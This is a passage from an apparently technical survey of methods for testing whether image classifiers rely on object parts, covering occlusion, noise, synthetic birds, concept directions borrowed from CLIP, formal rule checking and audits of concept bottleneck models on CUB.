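Covering a part is simpler than exchanging it, since it needs no donor and no alignment. *HOLMES* (Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) automates this for photographs without part masks. It looks up the visible parts of a class in a database and collects pictures of each part from an annotated dataset or a web search. It then trains a part detector on the classifier's features. To cover a horse's head, it computes a Grad-CAM map for the detector's "head" output and paints grey the 17% of the picture where the map is brightest. The head's score is the percentage drop in the classifier's confidence in "horse".

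The researchers tested VGG16, an older convolutional network. On PASCAL-Part, a dataset with annotated parts, covering one part lowered the network's confidence by 49% on average. Covering the most important part in each picture lowered it by 82%. On 81 classes from ImageNet, the figures were 42% and 73%.

These drops are large, but they lack a control. A grey area of the same size might lower the confidence considerably anywhere on the animal. The mask also covers the same share of the picture for a tail as for a torso, so covering a small part hides much of what surrounds it. Dibitonto and colleagues acknowledge that the masks for a horse's legs and hooves can be nearly identical, and that a mask for the legs may include grass. If the classifier uses the grass, the effect measured for the legs includes the effect of the grass.

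### Pictures unlike any in the training set

A classifier learns from ordinary photographs, so its behaviour on pictures with grey or black holes may have little to do with how it handles ordinary ones. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how serious this problem is by blacking out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and recording ResNet-50's predictions.

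When researchers blacked out squares in a picture of a flatworm, the network classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. Over many pictures, its predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as mazes and crossword puzzles. The label often changed even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original one.

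The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that removing pixels can add information, because the model may base its prediction on the pattern of the holes. A single grey patch looks less like a crossword than scattered squares do, but Dibitonto and colleagues observed that a uniform fill creates new shapes, which can push the prediction towards objects of a similar shape.

The outline of a mask can also hide a classifier's reliance on a part. If someone paints a lobster's claws grey exactly to their edges, the picture still shows the shape of two claws. A classifier that recognises claws by their shape may still recognise them, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it does not rely on them. A rectangular cover hides the outline, but it also hides the plate between the pincers. Covering can therefore exaggerate a part's effect or conceal it, and a control patch elsewhere in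 the picture corrects only for the exaggeration.

Jain and colleagues tried two remedies. The first works for vision transformers, which process an image as separate patches, so a researcher can leave some out without filling the gap. When patches were removed, the transformer they tested usually kept its prediction or changed it to a related class. But a lobster's antenna is much thinner than a patch, so removing it this way also removes some of the plate. The remaining patches also carry their positions, so the network could in principle still infer the shape of the gap.

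The other remedy is to retrain the network on pictures with half the squares missing. The retrained ResNet changed its predictions much less often when unimportant squares were removed. But retraining produces a new model, which may rely on different parts than the model the researcher set out to test.

These results also affect LIME saliency maps, which depend on hiding patches. Jain and colleagues computed these maps for ResNet-50 with eight fill colours. The regions ranked most important agreed between colours only slightly more than randomly chosen regions would. An overlap score based on such a map may partly reflect the choice of fill.

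### Adding noise instead of a cover

Noise disturbs a region without erasing it. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise to either the object or the background in the RIVAL10 photographs. If noise on the object reduces accuracy more, the classifier probably relies more on the object. To compare models that differ in their general tolerance of noise, they defined relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

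RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average, so RFS ranges from −1 to 1. If accuracy is 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the average is 70% and RFS is 0.20 / 0.60, or about 0.33.

All the models were more than 90% accurate on clean pictures, but their RFS differed considerably. It was lowest for ResNets with adversarial training, which makes a network resist tiny changes to its input that are designed to fool it. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues, because earlier work had found that networks that rely more on the background are more vulnerable to such changes. The results also varied by class. For pictures of ships, noise on the background often did more damage than noise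 on the ship.

On average, Grad-CAM maps overlapped the objects by similar amounts for all these models, although their RFS differed. This agrees with the result for tinted hulls, where a large change in dependence also did not show up in the map.

Adding the same noise to the object and to the background provides a rough control, since a model that is simply sensitive to noise loses accuracy in both cases. The control is rough because the two regions differ in size, but the researchers got similar results after adjusting the noise for this. A harder problem is that the result can depend on the amount of noise. In transformers, RFS rose as the noise became stronger, so weak and strong noise would lead to different conclusions about the same model.

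These comparisons concern the whole object. A researcher could test "wing → bird" in the same way by adding noise to the wings and, as a control, to an area of the same size elsewhere on the bird.

### Birds built for removal

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids unnatural edits by using computer-generated birds with five removable parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To remove the beak, the program draws the scene again without it, which leaves no hole, seam or grey patch.

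The 50,000 training pictures include birds with missing parts, so that a bird without a beak is as familiar to the network as a complete one. If the remaining parts fit several species, the network learns to treat all of those species as equally correct.

The researchers used the birds to judge explanation methods. They removed each part in turn, measured how far the score for the species fell, and checked whether the explanation ranked the parts in the same order. Across 24 combinations of model and method, the explanations tended to find the important areas but were generally unreliable about which part mattered more. This is further reason not to treat a part's brightness on a saliency map as a measure of how much the model depends on it.

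Such clean edits work only for networks trained on these birds, so researchers cannot use them to find out whether an existing classifier uses the beak of a real woodpecker. Hesse and colleagues accept that their pictures do not fully represent natural ones. Their dataset is more useful for checking a test before researchers apply it to photographs.

### Parts that can replace each other

Even a perfect edit can miss a part that the classifier uses, because another part may be enough without it. The table gives hypothetical scores for three classifiers that recognise cats, with edits that have no side effects:

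| Removed | Either part is enough | Each part adds something | Neither part matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Eyes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Ears | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Eyes and ears | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Removing one part at a time cannot distinguish the first classifier from the third. Both would fail "eyes → cat" and "ears → cat" in every photograph, although the first depends heavily on having one or the other. Removing both parts reveals the difference. Subtracting the sum of the two single drops from the drop after joint removal gives 0.65 for the first classifier and 0 for the other two. A clearly positive value means that the parts can replace each other.

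Redundancy of this kind is probably common. Hesse and colleagues drew their 50 species at random from 2,592 possible combinations of parts. By a rough calculation, the tail and wings alone are enough to identify about 40% of the species, and the tail, wings and beak about 80%. A network could still identify such a species if the bird's eyes or feet were removed. The researchers therefore list every set of parts that is enough to identify a species, and compare an explanation with the set it matches best. They also concede that removing parts one at a time assumes each part acts independently, which may not be true of a real network.

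In the HOLMES results, covering the most important part lowered confidence by 95% for Persian cats but by only 23% for zebras. This may be because a zebra has stripes on its head, body and legs, so covering one of these parts leaves the stripes on the others visible. That could also explain why stripes rank low in the tables by Hinns and Martens, but neither study tested this explanation.

HullProbe accounts for redundancy by using its 64 combinations to measure a cell's influence both when the other cells are intact and when they come from a donor. In the cat example, removing the eyes changes the label only if the ears are also gone. The eyes would therefore have an influence of 0.5, whereas removing one part at a time would give them 0.

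For the ships, the separate effects of single cells explained 63% of the variation across the combinations, and pairs explained another 17%. Exchanging a single cell changed the prediction for 44% of the ships with at least one of the available donors. Most of the dependence was therefore additive, but single swaps alone would not have been sufficient.

Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Five parts have 32 combinations, but the 15 parts marked in the CUB bird photographs have 32,768, and using several donors multiplies the number of tests. Mohammad and Younis put the practical limit at about eight parts. Testing only pairs would reduce the 15 parts to 105 joint removals, but would miss a classifier that can fall back on a third part. A part list can help, because its alternatives show which parts people expect can replace each other. If the list contains "claw → lobster" and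 "antenna → lobster", the claw and antenna are the obvious candidates for joint removal.

### An agent that chooses its own edits

These tests all start with a list of parts. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) instead let a language-model agent decide what to change. The agent receives a vision model and an object, such as "teddy bear". It proposes an attribute that the vision model may rely on, generates or edits pictures to test the proposal, and revises it based on the scores.

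When the agent reaches a conclusion, a second stage tests it on new pictures. A separate copy of the language model describes scenes that should get high scores if the conclusion is right and scenes that should get low ones, and an image generator turns the descriptions into pictures. In one case, the agent had concluded that a model gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. The new pictures did not support this, because the highest scores went to bears that a child was playing with, so the agent changed its hypothesis. The agent can run up to ten rounds of these tests but usually stops after two to four.

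Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 artificial models with built-in preferences. Its conclusions predicted the models' scores better than the conclusions of an agent without the second stage did. When they applied it to widely used models, the agent concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that YOLOv8, a program for detecting objects in street scenes, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

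A part list contains the parts a classifier should use. The agent instead forms hypotheses about what the classifier does use and revises them based on the results. It can therefore find that a classifier relies on classrooms or crosswalks, which nobody would put on a list of parts. But if the agent never mentions claws, a developer cannot tell whether the classifier ignores them or the agent never tested them. Testing every part on a fixed list shows which ones have no effect.

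The agent's edits also control for less than a swap does. Two generated pictures of a teacher, one in a classroom and one in a park, may also differ in clothing, pose and lighting. Using several pictures of each setting averages out some of these differences, but not those that usually come with a classroom, such as children or a whiteboard. Li and colleagues warn that the method depends on the quality of the generated pictures, and that the language model's assumptions may limit what it tests.

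Redundancy also makes the agent more likely to miss attributes. Li and colleagues built five models that required two attributes together, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach, and five for which either attribute was enough. The agent identified both attributes in 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second. They suggest that it tends to stop once it has found one attribute that works. The groups are very small, but the result is what we would expect from the table of eyes and ears.

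### Matching the edit to the requirement

Removing a part and exchanging it test different things. Every car has wheels, so swapping the wheels between two models of car tests whether the classifier uses what is distinctive about one model's wheels, not whether it needs wheels to recognise a car. The near-zero result for wheels on the 196 car models therefore counts against a requirement such as "five-spoke wheel → this model", but testing "wheel → car" would require removing the wheels.

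The choice of method also depends on the object. HullProbe needs parts that line up from one picture to the next, as they do for ships and for cars seen from the side. Mohammad and Younis exclude animals because animals' bodies bend and people photograph them from every angle. A lobster may hold one claw in front of the other, and a claw from another photograph would rarely fit. An image generator could redraw only the claws. Mohammad and Younis propose such edits as an independent check on their own swaps, since the side effects would be different. For now, researchers have to use covers and noise for most animal photographs, and the control matters most with these methods.

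None of these studies reports a satisfaction rate. To compute one, a researcher would have to set a minimum corrected effect, such as a drop of 0.1, and count the photographs that reach it. Each photograph's result would depend on a handful of edits, so she would need several donors or fills per photograph to keep chance differences between edits from affecting which photographs count as counterexamples.

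## Checking part requirements as rules on the model's internal representations

Researchers can look for a part inside the network. After a classifier has processed a photograph of a truck, its second-to-last layer holds a few hundred numbers, from which the final layer computes the class scores. If researchers can tell from those numbers how strongly the network represents wheels, they can check a rule such as "when the prediction is 'truck', wheels should be more strongly represented than ears", without part masks or edited pictures. However, such a rule only tests what the network encodes, and the class scores may not depend on it.

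### Parts in single filters

The simplest place to look for a part is a filter, a small pattern detector that a convolutional network slides across the picture. Early studies suggested that networks learn parts, based on a few photographs in which a filter responded to wheels or faces. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested this idea systematically on an object-detection version of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012.

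They first used existing boxes around 105 parts of 16 kinds of object and treated each filter as a part detector. They helped the filters a lot, using one program to shift and resize the region of each response to fit the part, another to pick the best combination of filters, and test photographs from the network's own training set. Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts reached an average precision of 30%, a threshold the researchers call generous. The filters generally detected large parts better than small ones (correlation 0.7). Average precision was about 64% for bicycle wheels and about 7% for horses' ears.

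The existing boxes did not cover every part, so the researchers also had two expert annotators identify what the filters responded to. For each of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer and each kind of object, an annotator looked at the ten photographs with the strongest responses. If the highlighted areas showed the same thing in at least seven of them, the annotator named it. The annotators divided the work, and on the portion they both did, they chose the same type of answer 79% of the time.

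On average, only 7% of the filters responded to a semantic part of a given kind of object. Another 3% responded to background and 10% to something else, such as a colour or a piece of a part. The annotators could not identify what most of the rest responded to. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats, so naming a filter after a part may be accurate for only one class.

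The 79% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most answers were "no" and two people answering at random in the same proportions would agree a little over 60% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether the network used these filters by setting each filter's output to zero and measuring the drop in the class score. On average, only nine filters per class made a clear difference. Filters that respond to parts are rare in the network overall, but they made up 40% of this group. Switching off all nine lowered the average score by 48.6 points from 69.2, while switching off the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8.

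### A direction learned from examples

A network may also spread its information about a part over many filters. Researchers then treat the numbers in a layer as a vector z and look for a direction v that indicates the part:

strength of the part = v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …

To find v, they train a linear probe on pictures with and without the part, and its weights form the direction.

Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, developed this approach for networks that detect objects in automated driving. Safety rules for these networks often mention things the networks don't output, such as eyes in the rule "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". Schwalbe attaches a small model that detects eyes to one of the network's layers, then checks the rule with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Each image gets a consistency score, which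 developers can use as safety evidence or monitor while the system runs. She reports that these scores revealed a substantial number of errors.

This kind of monitor can work even if the detector does not rely on eyes. If the network encodes an eye but detects no obstacle there, the mismatch is a useful warning.

### Directions borrowed from CLIP

Learning a direction from examples requires labelled pictures for every concept. CLIP was trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so the vector for a caption such as "a photo with wheels" can serve as the direction for wheels without labelled pictures.

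That direction belongs to CLIP, though, and the classifier under test has its own internal numbers. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) reports that a simple linear map can translate between the two surprisingly well, even for quite different networks. The map has the form

CLIP vector ≈ Mz + d

where researchers choose the matrix M and the vector d to make the error as small as possible over a set of training photographs. They need no labels for this, since they only have to run both models on the same pictures.

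### Rules in Con_spec

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used this map to check rules about parts. They write the rules in a small formal language, Con_spec, with three kinds of statement about a photograph x:

- predict(x, truck): the classifier labels x as a truck;
- wheels > ears: "wheels" is stronger in x than "ears";
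- hasCon(x, wheels): "wheels" is stronger in x than every other concept on a chosen list, which normally contains only concepts irrelevant to x.

Developers can combine these with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". A rule can go from concepts to a class, for example "if x has wheels and is metallic but has no ears, the prediction should be truck or car". The experiments mostly go from a class to concepts:

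predict(x, truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "truck". To check the rule, a program passes the numbers in the classifier's second-to-last layer through the map to get a vector in CLIP's space. It also runs dozens of captions about wheels through CLIP and averages the results to get a direction for wheels, and does the same for ears. It then computes the cosine similarity between the photograph's vector and each direction, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the similarity is 0.24 for wheels and 0.17 for ears, the rule holds because the value for wheels is higher. The rule applies only to predictions of "truck", so it would also hold if the classifier had labeled the photograph "deer".

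Comparing two concepts avoids setting a threshold for when "wheels" counts as present. But the rule also holds if the similarities are 0.03 and 0.01, when the network barely represents either concept. It is therefore much weaker than "wheels → truck", which requires the classifier to use the wheels.

### The rules for RIVAL10

Mangal and colleagues derived their rules from the 18 attributes labelled in the RIVAL10 photographs. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if annotators had marked it in more than 70% of the class's training photographs. Trucks have six relevant attributes: wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall. Pairing each of these six with each of the 12 other attributes gives 72 rules for trucks, and the ten classes together have 522. The researchers expect that experts will write the rules in practice.

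This procedure selects attributes that are common in a class, whether or not they help to identify it. Wheels are relevant to both cars and trucks, so the rules about wheels can't distinguish them. For frogs, the only relevant attribute is "wet", so a classifier that recognised frogs by the water around them might satisfy all 17 frog rules.

The classifier was ResNet18, a small convolutional network. Its accuracy was 96.73%, while CLIP reached 98.79% by choosing the class name that best matched each picture. On test photographs, the map from ResNet18 explained about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors (R² = 0.786).

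The researchers measured how often each comparison held in the test photographs of its class. For trucks, the percentages were consistently high in CLIP, except for rules involving "text", and the trends for ResNet18 were similar. The percentages include trucks whose wheels are hidden and trucks that the classifier mislabels, so they are not quite satisfaction rates.

Mangal and colleagues took the high percentages as evidence that the map and the concept directions are good. By the same reasoning, a low percentage would be evidence against the map, although the classifier could equally be at fault. They then kept only the rules that held in more than 95% of the training photographs. In their separate check of CLIP, this left 37 of the 72 truck rules and 32 of the 45 car rules. They therefore never formally checked a rule that a model broke in one photograph out of ten.

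### Searching for a counterexample

The formal check covers more than the available photographs. A solver (a program that searches for numbers meeting a set of conditions) looks for any internal vector in a given region that is classified as "truck" even though ears are stronger than wheels. If none exists, the rule is proved for that region. The search takes at most a few seconds because both the map and ResNet18's final layer are linear.

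For example, a toy network might have only two internal numbers, a and b. It predicts "truck" when a + b is greater than 1, and it represents wheels more strongly than ears when a is greater than b. Three photographs of trucks have the values (0.9, 0.3), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.5). The smallest box around these points runs from 0.7 to 0.9 for a and from 0.3 to 0.6 for b. The rule that wheels are stronger than ears holds throughout the box because a is always greater than b there.

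Adding a fourth truck at (0.55, 0.5), which also obeys the rule, stretches the box to include the point (0.55, 0.6). The model still predicts "truck" at that point, but ears are stronger than wheels by 0.05. The solver reports a counterexample, although all four photographs satisfy the rule and there may be no photograph at that point.

ResNet18 has 512 internal numbers, so a box around its photographs contains a vast number of such combinations. Mangal and colleagues tried boxes around all photographs that the model labelled "truck", around only the correctly labelled ones, and around smaller groups that produced similar internal patterns. They also measured the size of the worst violation in each box. In the larger boxes, the worst violation was small for "rectangular > patterned" and large for "wheels > coloured eyes".

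Violations were smaller in the box around correct predictions than in the box around all predictions. The researchers expected this, since a model should satisfy more rules when its predictions are correct. But the first box lies inside the second, so its worst violation could not have been larger. The smaller groups gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars, most of which had even smaller violations. Three of these boxes had no violations, but each contained only one photograph's vector.

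For CLIP, the solver found a counterexample to every rule. The worst violations grew from about 0.3 to about 6 as the boxes widened from 0.25 to 2 standard deviations on either side of the average. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the rules hold only in small regions, and that many violations come from points in the boxes that don't correspond to realistic pictures. The percentages on real photographs are therefore more informative about the classifier than the proofs are.

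### Using the rules to find faults

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) dropped the proofs and used the same ResNet18, map and attributes for debugging. They arrange the comparisons in an 18-by-18 grid, which they call a semantic heatmap. Each cell gives the share of photographs in which one attribute is stronger than another. Unlike a saliency map, the heatmap does not show regions of the picture.

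The researchers first try to determine whether an error arises in the encoder, which turns the image into internal numbers, or in the head, here the final layer, which turns those numbers into a class. When ResNet18 mislabels an image that CLIP labels correctly, they pass ResNet18's internal numbers through the map and use CLIP to classify the result. They attribute the error to the encoder if this classification is also wrong, and to the head if it is right, since the numbers then apparently contained the necessary information.

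ResNet18 mislabelled 163 test photographs, of which CLIP labelled 145 correctly. To validate the method, the researchers also damaged the network on purpose by randomising some of its weights:

| Planted damage | Errors blamed on encoder | Errors blamed on head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| All convolutional layers of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

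The method was right in over 90% of cases when the damage was in the head or spread through the encoder. But when the damage was in one block of the encoder, it attributed 72% of the errors to the head. The original split of 61 to 84 is therefore uncertain.

The researchers compared the heatmaps of correct and incorrect predictions for trucks. For errors attributed to the encoder, several comparisons involving wheels or text held 25 to 45 percentage points less often than for correct predictions. They suggest that the model has trouble with these attributes. However, only eight trucks had such errors, so a gap of that size corresponds to about two to four photographs.

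### Filtering predictions at run time

Hu and colleagues also used the heatmaps to flag doubtful predictions while a classifier is in use. For each class, they made one grid from correct predictions and one from wrong ones. The program then makes a grid of yes-or-no comparisons for each new photograph and flags the prediction if that grid is more similar to the one from wrong predictions. This takes much less computing than running CLIP on every picture.

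The researchers report about 80% accuracy, but their detailed results for ordinary errors are inconsistent. The filter caught between 50% and 100% of the errors in each class, yet they give the overall rate as 16.3%, which is impossible if both results describe the same photographs. The test also contained only about 40 errors, or roughly four per class.

For trucks, the filter caught 80% of the errors but also flagged 39% of the correct predictions. If a classifier predicted "truck" 1,000 times and was wrong 30 times, the filter would catch 24 of the errors but also flag about 378 correct predictions, so only 6% of its warnings would be justified. The filter did better on pictures altered to fool the classifier. For the three attacks that change many pixels slightly, it caught 68% to 74% of the altered pictures and passed 79% to 95% of the unaltered ones.

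### Encoded but not used

Even a perfect reading of the internal numbers would not show that the classifier uses wheels. Suppose a network encodes a photograph as 0.9 for wheels, 0.1 for ears and 0.8 for road, and computes the truck score as three times the value for road. The rule "wheels > ears" holds, but the score would be the same if the value for wheels were zero.

The 14 trucks that Hu and colleagues attributed to head errors suggest that, in a real network too, encoding a truck's attributes is not enough to produce the label "truck". Only two of the 72 truck comparisons differed by more than 20 percentage points between these trucks and the correctly labelled ones, yet the final layer chose another class for them.

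Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) similarly object in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* that mapping a whole picture's features into CLIP describes what is visible, not necessarily what led to the prediction. In their example, the earlier method explains the prediction "cat" with the word "cushions". Their own method selects the internal units that contribute most to the prediction, generates an image that activates those units strongly, and has CLIP describe that image. For the cat, this produces "whisker spots".

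This is closer to what the classifier uses, but the description comes from a list of 130 candidates that language models wrote for the predicted class, some of them after seeing the photograph. Such a list probably favours plausible parts over unexpected shortcuts.

CLIP's directions may also be less specific than their names. Captions that mention wheels usually describe vehicles, so a truck's representation may be closer to "wheels" than to "ears" even when its wheels are hidden. Researchers could test this on RIVAL10 by comparing trucks with visible wheels to trucks with hidden wheels. If "wheels" is equally strong in both groups, the rule detects vehicles rather than wheels.

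### Faults in the map or in CLIP

A broken rule is just as hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues found that comparisons such as "text > tail" often failed for trucks, and concluded that ResNet18 has trouble recognising text. But Mangal and colleagues had found that rules about text also did poorly in CLIP without ResNet18 or the map, so the direction for "text" probably caused the failures, at least in part.

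The two studies also interpret the same kind of error differently. ResNet18 labelled one ship a frog. CLIP labelled the ship correctly from the picture, but labelled it a frog when given ResNet18's numbers through the map. Mangal and colleagues cite this as evidence that the map does not align the two models perfectly, whereas Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to ResNet18's encoder. Running the same procedure on photographs that ResNet18 labels correctly would help to show which explanation is right. If CLIP often mislabelled those too, the map would be the more likely cause.

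CLIP has its own weaknesses as a reference. Hu and colleagues found that the accuracy of their version fell to 14.8% when they changed the brightness of the pictures. They acknowledge that the method works only for pictures that CLIP classifies correctly.

### Erasing a concept

To find out whether the classifier uses an encoded concept, researchers can remove it from the internal numbers and recompute the prediction. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, which shares three authors with the Con_spec study, do this with several erasure methods. One makes the smallest change to z that leaves it at right angles to the concept's direction. For a single direction v of length 1, this is

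z without the concept = z − (v · z)v

If the prediction changes, the classifier needed what was erased. Canizales and colleagues contrast this test with an influential 2018 method that measures how sensitive the output is to a concept but does not establish whether the concept is necessary or sufficient.

They also erase concepts in combination, because one concept may stand in for another. They look for two kinds of set:

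- a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all others are erased;
- a smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction when all others are kept.

If either "wheels" or "metallic" is enough for "truck", each forms a set of the first kind, and the two together form a set of the second kind. Erasing only one would not reveal the dependence, as with the classifier that could recognise cats by either eyes or ears.

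Keeping only "harbour" preserved the prediction in some correctly labelled pictures of ships, as did keeping only "forest" in some pictures of deer. Both are surroundings, and neither is among RIVAL10's 18 attributes, so none of the 522 rules could have revealed them.

Erasing one concept can also affect others, because their directions overlap. Suppose "wheels" and "metallic" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and both have a strength of 0.5 in a photograph. Erasing "wheels" also lowers "metallic" to 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2, so a change in the prediction could be due to the change in either concept. Similarly, "harbour" may preserve the label "ship" because its direction in CLIP contains information about ships. As with edits to a photograph, a control helps, such as erasing an irrelevant concept that changes z by the same amount.

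Erasing the concept does not by itself show that it depends on the wheels in the picture. To test this, a researcher could cover the wheels and check that both the internal strength of "wheels" and the truck score fall. She could then restore only the strength of "wheels" inside the network. If the score recovers, and strengthening an unrelated concept by the same amount does not have this effect, the classifier was using the wheels through that concept.

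## Auditing classifiers that were trained on part labels

Developers can also build the part list into the classifier by training a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the class from its concept predictions. This design does not guarantee that the class prediction rests on the parts themselves. For example, the model can report "black leg" for a bird whose legs are out of sight, because it has recognised the species and filled in the usual leg colour.

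### From photograph to concepts to class

The standard version for the CUB bird photographs has 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as "curved beak", and works in two stages:

1. The concept predictor, a neural network, looks at the photograph and gives each concept a score between 0 and 1.
2. The label predictor, often a single layer, computes a score for each of the 200 species from the concept scores.

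If the second stage is a single layer, the score for a species is a weighted sum:

species score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₁₂c₁₁₂

Suppose the concept "yellow belly" has a weight of 3 for "goldfinch" and a score of 0.9 in some photograph. It then adds 2.7 to the goldfinch score, and anyone can calculate this without a saliency map. A person who sees that the belly is white can set the concept score to 0 and recompute the predicted species.

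Developers can train the two stages separately or jointly. In joint training, mistakes about the species also change the concept predictor.

The label predictor uses only the concept scores to predict the species, but this does not show what produced those scores. The concept predictor receives the whole photograph, and its training labels do not specify where each concept is, so a high score for "yellow belly" may come from the head.

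### A bird with hidden feet

CUB's usual class-level labels, which come from a majority vote for each species, encourage predictors to infer a part's attributes from the rest of the bird. Suppose a species has black legs, which are visible in 60 of 100 photographs. All 100 get the label "black leg". A predictor that labels leg colour only when the legs are visible matches the label in 60 photographs. One that recognises the species by its head and infers the leg colour matches it in all 100, so training favours that predictor.

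In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that class-level labels agreed with the original image-level labels on about 82% of image-concept pairs, or 84% when counting only labels the annotator was certain about. Yet concept bottleneck models match about 95% of the class-level labels. The researchers conclude that a model can reach accuracy far above 82% only if it predicts concepts from cues to the species.

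Hidden parts account for only about a third of the disagreements, or roughly 6% of all pairs. In the rest, the annotator saw a concept that the majority vote had removed, for example because only the males of the species have it. A model that copies the species' labels is scored as correct on these pairs even though it marks a visible concept as absent.

A model that detects visible parts correctly could exceed the 82% limit, because a single paid worker labelled each photograph and may have missed some of those parts. If the worker overlooked a visible black leg, for example, the class-level label is still correct, and a model that detects the leg will match it. Nobody knows how far above 82% such a model could score.

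Another of the audit's results supports its conclusion. Models trained on class-level labels matched the image-level labels about 81% of the time, which the audit treats as a sign that the two sets of labels are broadly consistent. But a program that knew the species and looked up that species' labels would score 82%.

### More accurate than the concepts allow

Saralajew and colleagues tested how well the concepts identify a species by training classifiers on the image-level labels, without the photographs. The best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since a photograph shows the exact shade of a wing and a yes-or-no label does not. The rest has to come from information that the concepts do not cover.

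The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the species from a model's concept scores, and compared the probe's accuracy with the model's. They also tested the concept embedding model, a variant that represents each concept by a vector as well as a score and computes the species from the vectors.

| Model | Training labels | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on scores rounded to yes or no |
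|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | Image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | Image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The embedding model is considerably more accurate than would be possible from its scores alone. A probe on its vectors recovers nearly all of the difference, so the vectors contain information about the species that is not in the scores. Someone who inspects the scores therefore sees only part of the basis for the prediction. The ordinary bottleneck model has a much smaller gap, which may be due to differences in how the probe and the model's own label predictor learn.

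Earlier researchers proposed rounding the scores so that differences such as 0.7 versus 0.8 could not carry extra information. With class-level labels, rounding removes almost no information, because 112 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the species.

### Where the species cues get in

Saralajew and colleagues then redesigned the concept predictor step by step. They replaced the usual network with BagNets, which compute each feature from a small square of the photograph and cannot combine evidence from distant parts of the bird. They trained these versions only on the class-level concept labels.

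| What each feature can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of a probe on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel squares, the scores carry about as much information about the species as the image-level labels do. The researchers conclude that most of the class information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside the local patch. The drop from 72% to 43% probably overstates this somewhat, because small patches also make real concepts, such as wing shape, harder to recognise. The researchers also acknowledge that changing the network may alter more than the patch size.

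Joint training had the opposite effect. In the 33-pixel model, it raised the probe's species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered the accuracy of the concept scores from 90% to 71%.

### Leg colour read from the head

In a BagNet, each concept score comes from one known patch, so the researchers could check whether that patch was near the right part. In photographs 224 pixels wide, they counted a patch as near if its centre was within about 34 pixels of the annotated point.

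| Concepts about the | Class-level training | Image-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

After training on class-level labels, the model used the head, which is a good guide to the species, to predict most concepts about the body, wings and tail. Image-level labels made this much less common. But they did not help with legs, even though the researchers tested only photographs where the legs were visible. A randomly chosen point would be close enough about 7% of the time, so neither model located legs better than chance.

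The audit also blurred parts and recorded the change in the matching concept score. In the 33-pixel model, blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their concepts by 0.14. In the concept embedding model, blurring the matching part lowered the score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.017 for a random area, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. Scores very close to 1 can barely move even when the model loses real evidence, but a person reading them still couldn't tell why the species had changed.

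This also makes human corrections less reliable. If the score for "curved beak" tracks the species, the label predictor learns to treat the score as evidence of the species. When a person corrects the score after looking at the beak, the new number describes the beak, but the label predictor still treats it as evidence of the species. Saralajew and colleagues did not test such corrections directly.

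### Concepts that nearly always occur together

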